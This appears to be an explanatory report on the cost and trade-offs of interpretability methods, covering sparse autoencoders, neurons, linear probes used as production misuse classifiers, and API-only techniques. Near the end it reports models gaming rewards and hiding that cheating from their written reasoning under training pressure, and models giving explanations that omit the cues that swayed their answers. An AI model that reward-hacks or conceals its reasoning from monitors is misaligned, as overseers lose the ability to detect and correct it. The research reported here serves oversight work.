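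Storage on this scale also has to be fast, because an SAE is so shallow that it processes activations very quickly. A single training job on Gemma 2 9B needed to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk. DeepMind built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training jobs. When one job fell behind, the servers could reread the data to supply the batches it had missed.

Lieberum and colleagues expect storing activations to be generally cheaper than regenerating them, but this depends on the price of storage. Regenerating the activations for one location in Gemma 2 9B takes about 256 hours on an A100 GPU running at half its peak speed. If a university rents GPUs at $2 an hour and storage at $20 per terabyte per month, regenerating the activations would cost about $500 each time, while storing all 115 terabytes for a month would cost $2,300. At those prices, the university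 should store the activations only if it plans to reuse them several times within the month.

He and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, chose to generate activations during training. They point out that a token takes up 2 bytes, while its activation in Llama 3.1 8B takes up 8,192, even at half the precision DeepMind used. The language model fills a buffer with activations, which the code shuffles because activations from the same document resemble one another. The SAE then trains on random samples from the buffer. Once it has used half the activations, the language model refills the buffer and the code shuffles it again.

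With this method, one A100 is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size. He and colleagues estimate that saving the activations first would have required about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 megabytes per second. The drawback is repeated work, because they trained two sizes of dictionary at each of 128 locations and each size needed its own run of the language model. A full pass through Llama 3.1 8B takes about ten times as many operations per token as training a 32,768-feature dictionary, so most of the computation in such a run produces activations that the group then discards.

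DeepMind and the academic group at Fudan both had the weights of the models they studied, and they trained similar kinds of SAE. They differed mainly in how much storage and how many chips they had. This affected how they trained their SAEs, but the Fudan group still covered every layer of an 8-billion-weight model.

### A harvest from a trillion-weight model

Larger models were harder for outsiders to study. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* how it collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Moonshot developed the model, so Goodfire worked as an outsider, using downloaded weights.

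Goodfire started from SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently, and added code to copy out the activations. Such programs merge unrelated prompts into one batch, cut long prompts into pieces and split the model's weights across several GPUs, so it is hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. Goodfire recorded the residual stream at a point in the layer where the eight GPUs had already combined their partial results, so it didn't have to reassemble them. It also used only existing text. A model can process many tokens of existing text at once but has to generate new text one token at a time.

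To keep disk writes from slowing everything down, the code first copies each batch of activations to a reserved area of GPU memory. This copy is fast, and the model moves on to the next batch while other parts of the program transfer the data to main memory, work out which text each activation came from, compress the data and save it.

Goodfire needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. The activations take up about 33 terabytes after compression. Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second. At that speed, the job takes about 60 hours on one node (about 480 GPU-hours), or six hours on ten nodes. At 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example of an unoptimised set-up, it would have taken about a year.

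Harvesting the activations was also fairly cheap because Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 32 billion of its weights on each token. The formula 2NT gives 1.9×10²⁰ operations, about a third more than it gives for DeepMind's 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,400.

This makes it hard to argue that only a model's developer can afford to apply dictionary learning to a very large model. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. Goodfire doesn't give the dictionary's size or training cost, but we can use the cost model to make an estimate. Kimi K2's residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide, so a dictionary of a million features would take about 2.7×10²⁰ operations to train on 3 billion tokens. If the GPUs ran at the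 same effective speed as in the harvest, the whole project would take a little over 1,100 GPU-hours, or about $3,500 at the same rental price.

A comprehensive set would cost much more. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so the residual stream alone would fill about 2 petabytes, and training a million-feature dictionary for each layer would take about 41,000 GPU-hours, or over $120,000. A well-funded outside laboratory could pay that, but few university groups could. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could use about four GPUs at a time, while Goodfire needed eight just to hold the model. Goodfire also had engineers who could modify SGLang, whose salaries aren't counted in the 480 GPU-hours. It has since described its method publicly, which should make the engineering easier to repeat.

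### Cheaper dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues called for much more efficient algorithms and did not think larger budgets alone would solve the problem. They suggested either reducing the compute needed to run each SAE or making SAEs learn rare features from less data.

In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) borrowed the mixture-of-experts design from language models. A Switch SAE consists of several smaller SAEs and a router that chooses one of them for each activation. If eight small SAEs share the features equally, each activation passes through only an eighth of the dictionary, which cuts training compute almost eightfold. With the same training compute, Switch SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK SAEs, and their features were about as easy to interpret. However, two of the small SAEs can learn the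 same feature, which wastes space in the dictionary.

Making an SAE more efficient to train does not reduce the compute needed to harvest activations. For a single 16,384-feature dictionary on Gemma 2 9B, training accounts for only about 4% of the total compute, so reducing it would save very little. With 34 million features, training takes about 80 times as much compute as harvesting, and a Switch design could save most of the total. The Switch design most helps groups that already train very large dictionaries or can share one harvest among many smaller ones.

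Only a few dozen or a few hundred features are active on each token, so most of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips these multiplications, and McDougall and colleagues adapted it for Gemma Scope 2. The encoder still has to score every feature to find out which are active, so by the cost model the code can reduce training compute to about a sixth of the original at best.

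Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) builds its dictionary from activations taken directly from the model, adding a new one only when the existing entries can't approximate it well. This avoids gradient training and requires far less text, so there are fewer activations to collect.

Researchers can also share a dictionary between layers. Features often persist from one layer to the next, so separate dictionaries may learn the same feature many times. But sharing saves compute only if the joint dictionary needs fewer features or tokens than the separate ones combined. The shared dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are meant instead to trace computations that run through several layers, and they take more compute to train than single-layer ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The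 number of connections between layers therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, which gives 1,953 connections.

McDougall and colleagues reduced the computing needed by skipping the zeros and starting from dictionaries they had already trained on single layers, but they still describe multi-layer models as needing much more computing to train. They made cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. For the larger models, they trained a more limited shared dictionary on four layers of each model. The computing required is the most likely reason, although they don't say so directly.

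Reusing dictionaries also saves money. Zhengfu He and colleagues tested whether dictionaries trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B also worked on the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. They found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. For Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind adapted its existing dictionaries to the chat versions of the models with some further training, instead of training new ones from scratch.

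### Reading neurons instead

Studying a model's own neurons instead of training a dictionary takes the least compute. Each MLP layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies it by a fixed vector and adds the result back to the stream. It is similar to an SAE feature, except that it is already part of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, whereas He and colleagues' dictionaries for the same model contain about 21 million features.

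Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition seemed to explain this, and SAEs offered a way to separate the mixed concepts. If most neurons are interpretable after all, much of the spending on dictionaries may be unnecessary.

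Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used gradients to trace circuits through the neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, made a broader case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which re-examines InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after some standard improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis.

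Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire measured something easier to check, which is how many neurons a model needs for each token (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by just 2.9%.

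That result came from one model, so a pseudonymous researcher repeated the test on 23 open models, with the same limit on the loss, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). In the four families of ordinary, non-mixture models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. For a layer of 21,504 neurons, 21.5% is about 4,600. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries used fewer than 300 features per token to describe one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, although they reconstructed it imperfectly. The two tests measure different things, but they suggest that skipping the dictionary may leave a researcher with more units to read on each token.

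Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme also supported reading neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both the text that activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to passages about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

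A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A group that can't afford an SAE could therefore get useful results from neurons, particularly for steering.

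A researcher who studies neurons still has to run the model over a lot of text to find out what activates each one, and then describe hundreds of thousands of them, often with the help of another AI model. But there is no second network to train, and the researcher can keep only the few passages that activate each neuron most strongly. This mainly helps people who already have the weights, since outsiders can't read a closed model's neurons or train a dictionary on its activations.

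Researchers may also turn away from dictionaries for reasons other than cost. Anthropic has trained some of the largest dictionaries, and its interpretability team used to aim to break models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

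## Why are probes so cheap, and what do they give up?

Google DeepMind trained more than 2,000 dictionaries for the first Gemma Scope. In 2025, its interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because linear probes, which take far less compute, had beaten them at a practical task. A linear probe is a classifier small enough to train on a laptop once someone has collected the activations.

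### The arithmetic of a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w holds one weight for each of the d numbers in x, and b is a constant. The logistic function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples that have the property and close to 0 for the rest.

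A simpler version, which Heidari and colleagues used for their "evaluator" direction, needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the examples without the property (μ₀) from the average of those with it (μ₁):

w = μ₁ − μ₀

This difference-of-means probe ignores how the numbers in an activation vary together, which a trained probe can take into account.

Both versions need very little data. Kimi K2's residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide. If a researcher keeps one activation for each of 1,000 labelled examples, at 2 bytes per number, the set takes up about 14 megabytes. The activations Goodfire collected from one layer of the same model took up 33 terabytes, over two million times as much. At the speed Goodfire reached, running the model on 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would take about 36 seconds.

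A probe may need fewer than a thousand examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of examples, and cites earlier work in which truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800.

A probe also adds little computation, because the model already computes x to produce its reply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes activations as normally "used, then discarded". Probing one layer of Kimi K2 takes about 14,000 operations per token, while running the model takes about 64 billion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probing every layer of Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The probe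 estimate assumes 46 layers when the model has 62, but this hardly affects the comparison.

### Labels, shortcuts and access

A probe detects only the property it was built for, so one for harmful requests gives no information about flattery. Probes also need labelled examples, which developers often have a language model write. Anthropic trained one set of probes on about 70,000 prompts that Claude models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

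A probe can learn the mistakes in its labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single sparse autoencoder feature matched the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did.

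A probe can learn a shortcut even when its labels are correct. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a dataset of passages written by people and by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could do well by reading the final character. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar problem when comparing harmful and harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. Testing on held-out examples from the same source doesn't expose such a shortcut, because it works on those examples too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore warns that a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 may still not be identifying malicious content.

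Both groups discovered these shortcuts by looking at SAE features, but Kantamneni and colleagues then found that they hadn't needed the SAE. They ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the tokens where it scored highest were mostly punctuation.

Probes can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested this by withholding certain combinations during training. SAEs failed the test too, so this weakness is not a reason to prefer them over probes.

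A probe needs activations, so an ordinary API user can't train one on a closed model. The user could pay to run an open-weight model on the same conversations and probe that instead, but the probe would show how that model represents the conversations, not how the closed one does. A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on. For a new model, the developer can reuse the labelled examples but has to collect activations and fit the probe's weights again.

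### Probes against dictionary features

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. Since DeepMind and the Fudan group had already published these dictionaries, the comparison did not include the compute used to train them.

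For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average scores differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on those alone. They expected this to help most when data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns. So they tested small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training data.

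To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without the option. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when training sets were small or classes were unbalanced. In the other two conditions, validation results would be misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did no better.

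One feature failed because it tracked the English words "living room" rather than the idea. It identified the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it. At first, their SAE probes used only the last token and won on 2.2% of datasets. When they took each feature's highest score anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%. They then improved the ordinary probes in a similar way, with a learned weighting of all the tokens, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

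DeepMind's test was narrower but closer to a real use. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training). They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

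The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this new material. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new sources and jailbreaks. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, and its AUROC on the new material was about 0.04 to 0.05 lower because the dictionary had lost some of the information needed for the task.

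Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they helped the linear probe by using SAE features to find and remove the shortcuts in their data. They say they might never have noticed the question marks without the SAEs.

### DeepMind's change of priority

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and suggested that the field had invested too much in the method. They based this on several failures, including other groups' attempts to use SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them. A team member later repeated that the probing result alone had not prompted the change.

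Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in that exchange that the experiment did not test SAEs fairly. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because a rule built from a few clear concepts won't necessarily generalise best. Marks also argued that a probe used only as a classifier isn't really an interpretability method, since nobody examines the direction it learned. On this view, DeepMind's result shows that one task didn't need interpretability. The team replied that a useful dictionary should help with tasks like detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

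A later test that didn't involve classification supports the team's doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

DeepMind's decision is useful evidence because the company had already paid for its SAEs and still found the probe better, whereas a university group might choose probes because it can't afford SAEs. Cost did affect how much the SAEs had to achieve to be worthwhile, though a lower price would not have changed their results on harmful intent. Smith and colleagues write that even several successes might not justify the expense of training and research, and they call for cheaper SAEs even at some loss of quality.

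Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of improving SAEs but did not abandon them. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and DeepMind released the larger Gemma Scope 2 later the same year.

### Probes on live traffic

AI companies screen requests to their models for serious misuse, such as attempts to get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's first system used separate language models as classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

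In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a method that needs less compute. Their best linear probes detected requests about biological weapons roughly as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. For confidentiality reasons, they give only an illustrative figure for the compute needed to run the probes, 0.1% of the main model's. They hadn't tested the probes against attackers deliberately trying to fool them.

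Google DeepMind then adapted probes for Gemini in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and compared its probes with a prompted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The overall error in this table is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

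| Measure | Plain linear probe | DeepMind's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

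The plain probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token, so a harmful request of 100 tokens hardly affects the average for a prompt of 900,000. The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Kramár and colleagues call their best probes comparable to Flash, which is fair for overall error, given its wide margins of uncertainty. But the selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash, so a company that gave more weight to missed attacks might disagree.

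Training on long prompts would also have solved the averaging problem, but it cost 22 times as much. At the width of Kimi K2, one million-token prompt produces about 14 gigabytes of activations from a single layer, a thousand times as much as the 1,000-example set produces. Kramár and colleagues could not fit all their long-prompt activations into their chips' memory, so they designed a probe that could learn from short prompts alone.

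A company can also use a probe to decide which requests need a closer look. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. The combination had a lower measured error than Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

Anthropic uses the same arrangement. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0.

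The 0.05% includes any requests the system was right to refuse, and it doesn't measure how many attacks got through. To test that, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the earlier design.

A probe's operations take little compute, but connecting it to a live service takes engineering. As in Goodfire's harvest, the software has to work out which activation belongs to which request. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool for this and says that teams otherwise have to modify the serving code. There are also small numerical differences between set-ups, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that they did not harm probes that read the prompt.

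### Does the cost of deployment select for probes?

Companies pay to train a method from their research budget and to run it on every request it checks from their deployment budget. A company may be able to afford a very expensive experiment but not a 25% increase in the cost of each reply.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues show how a limit on the compute used to run a system can change the choice of method. They compared several low-compute classifiers as the first stage of a two-stage system. Retraining the model's last layer generally gave the best results, using an illustrative 4.25% of the main model's compute. When they required the whole system to use less than 5%, a linear probe became the best first stage. Anthropic later found that a classifier that read both sides of the conversation caught more attacks but used 50% more compute than its earlier system. The company then turned to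 two-stage checking and probes to reduce compute.

Dictionary features lost to probes on accuracy, although they took little enough computation for live use. Scoring all the features in a million-feature dictionary at one layer of Kimi K2 would add about 22% to the model's computation, but a monitor needs only the few features that bear on its task. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature's score can be computed without the others, so 20 features would take only about 20 times as much computation as one probe, which is still negligible. The deployment budget mainly limits methods that run another language model on every request, including Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

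Developers use probes to improve accuracy as well as to save money. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them catches more attacks than using either alone. In Anthropic's system, the probe's score still makes up 55% of the final decision after the larger classifier has examined an exchange. The company has already paid to run the larger classifier by then, so it keeps the probe's score for accuracy.

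Probes that take almost no computation to run can still take a lot to develop. DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. It also trained each probe in its main comparison 100 times from different random starting points. This took far more computation than training one ordinary probe.

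Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what networks represent, not to reduce deployment costs. Those costs have since encouraged companies to adopt probes and design new kinds. DeepMind designed new probes to check million-token prompts without training on prompts that long. Anthropic developed a way to train probes that judge a reply as the model writes it, so that a harmless opening doesn't trigger an alarm just because similar openings have sometimes led to harmful text.

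## What can be learned about a model through its API alone?

Customers who use Claude or GPT-6 through an API can't probe either model's internal activations, but they can send any input and read the reply. Some APIs also return a few token probabilities or a summary of the model's reasoning. Researchers can learn a good deal this way, but the companies that run the APIs decide what to return, and some now return less than they used to.

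### Changing the input

The simplest experiment is to change part of an input and see whether the answer changes. In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin turned this into a general procedure called LIME. It treats a model as a function that returns a number, so it works on any design. To explain why a classifier labelled an email as spam, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted and records the classifier's score for each. It then fits a simple linear model g to the scores by minimising

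Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for the altered copy z, and π(z) gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient in g estimates how much that word raised or lowered the score.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier for telling wolves from huskies, which they had deliberately trained badly by using photos in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed 27 students some of its predictions, first alone and then with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

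A year later, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among the parts of an input. It averages the effect of adding a word over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a classifier of positive reviews scores an empty text 0.5, "not" 0.4, "bad" 0.1 and "not bad" 0.7. Adding "not" first lowers the score by 0.1 and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so its average effect is +0.25. The average effect of "bad" is −0.05. The two effects add up to 0.2, the full difference in score between the empty text and "not bad". An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the words, about a million for a 20-word text, so in practice SHAP uses samples or shortcuts.

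Both methods rely on inputs that nobody would normally write, and models can behave oddly on such inputs. In 2018, Feng and others removed words one by one from questions for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They cut one question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the word "did", and the model became more confident in its answer. *LEX-EC* (2026), which audits how language models classify personality, cites this work as a warning that behaviour on altered inputs may not explain the original prediction.

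LIME and SHAP need a numerical output, but a chatbot returns text, which varies even when the prompt doesn't. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore compares distributions of replies to measure how sensitive a model is to each token of a prompt. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) fits a simple local model, as LIME does, and measures how much each altered prompt differs in meaning from the original.

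Sampling makes these methods more expensive. Suppose a researcher changes each of a prompt's 200 tokens in turn and samples 20 replies of 300 tokens after each change. That takes 4,000 calls and about 2 million tokens, or $20 at an assumed price of $10 per million. A 2,000-token prompt would cost about $920, because there are more tokens to change and each call is longer. Anthropic also charges for reasoning tokens, including those the customer never sees, so 2,000 of them per reply would raise the cost of the $20 experiment to $100.

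*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much each sentence of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the reply, without further calls to the model. A separate network, trained on the model's past prompts and replies, learns which prompt and reply sentences belong together, and a second, smaller network uses this to make the estimates. However, the estimates come from an approximation of the model and could go out of date if the provider changes the model.

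The choice of changes to the prompt also matters. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) looks for ambiguous questions by applying a fixed set of rewrites, such as swapping "what" and "which", and checking which rewrites shift the answers most. These rewrites depend only on the question's wording, whereas a language model asked to rephrase the question might choose one reading and remove the ambiguity before anyone measured it.

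### Using token probabilities

Token probabilities let a researcher compare continuations that a model would rarely write. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model that has learned how the physical world works should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its first choice. Researchers test grammar similarly, by comparing the probability of a correct sentence with that of a copy with one small error. If the API returns only text, they have to ask the model which sentence is correct. This is a different task, and earlier work suggests that it favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which many closed models are.

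Researchers also use probabilities to estimate a model's confidence, for instance in a medical diagnosis. A model can write that it is 80% sure, but the probability it gives to its answer may be different. The probabilities can also carry information that is hard to get from text, as Aranguri found when using them to detect test awareness.

API outputs can reveal part of a model's internals. A transformer computes its token scores by multiplying its final vector, which contains d numbers, by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The scores for 100,000 tokens therefore depend on only d numbers. If someone collects the full list of scores for each of more than d prompts, only d of those lists will be linearly independent, which reveals d. In 2024, Carlini and others used this to measure d, the model's width, for two small OpenAI models, Ada (1,024) and Babbage (2,048), and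 to recover the final matrix of each, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. The API returned only the highest-scoring tokens, but it let customers raise any token's score, so the researchers could make each token appear in the results. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack.

The attack reached only the last layer, so it gives no access to the activations that most interpretability work relies on. It gives providers a security reason to limit the probabilities their APIs return, but those limits also block harmless experiments.

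OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers not to request token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so they don't return probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them with reasoning off, but a researcher is then studying a model without its usual reasoning. The guide gives no reason for the rule. In a forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user traces it back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The rule has not applied evenly since then. A user in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, still got some probabilities from GPT-5.1.

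In 2025, Google returned some token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 through its cloud service, while Anthropic's API returned none for Claude. Michaelov and colleagues note that some companies that host open-weight models also return token probabilities. A researcher who needs these probabilities may therefore choose a model because its API returns them, even if another model suits the question better.

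### Asking a model to explain itself

A researcher can ask a model why it gave an answer. The explanation is useful only if it helps to predict what the model will do next, which the researcher can test with new questions. In an example from Chen and others (2023), a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has failed to predict its behaviour. Chen and others found that explanations people considered plausible were not reliably better at predicting a model's answers than less plausible ones.

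Turpin and others (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention a cue planted in the prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples, and in one version they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". Cues like this reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models wrote an explanation before each answer, often giving plausible reasons for the wrong choice. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by a cue, only one mentioned the cue.

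The researchers knew what had influenced the models because they had planted it themselves. With an ordinary question, nobody knows this, so a researcher has to guess possible influences and vary them one at a time. An explanation that passes such tests may still be wrong about the computation, because the tests only show that it predicts the model's answers on the inputs the researcher tried.

### Reading written reasoning

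When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers don't have to ask it for an explanation. They can search the reasoning for signs of cheating or mentions of tests, but training can make the reasoning less informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

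If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

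This was one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would still have caught most of them. But the size of the problem may differ between models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini models score highly on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

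Google could study the run because it had the full reasoning. Outsiders used to get the full reasoning from some closed models too. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned it, but with Claude 4 Anthropic switched to summaries and told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the full reasoning, and a different model writes the summaries. Newer Claude models leave out even the summary unless the customer requests it, and several of them may refuse if asked to put their reasoning in the reply instead. Anthropic says it uses summaries for "preventing misuse" but doesn't describe the misuse.

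Google made a similar change to Gemini. A user complained in *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability* that Google had replaced the full reasoning with summaries without documenting the change, and that the original remained only in an encrypted "thought signature". The user guessed that Google wanted to stop competitors from learning from its models. OpenAI's API also returns encrypted reasoning. Customers can't read it, but they can send it back so that the model can continue from it.

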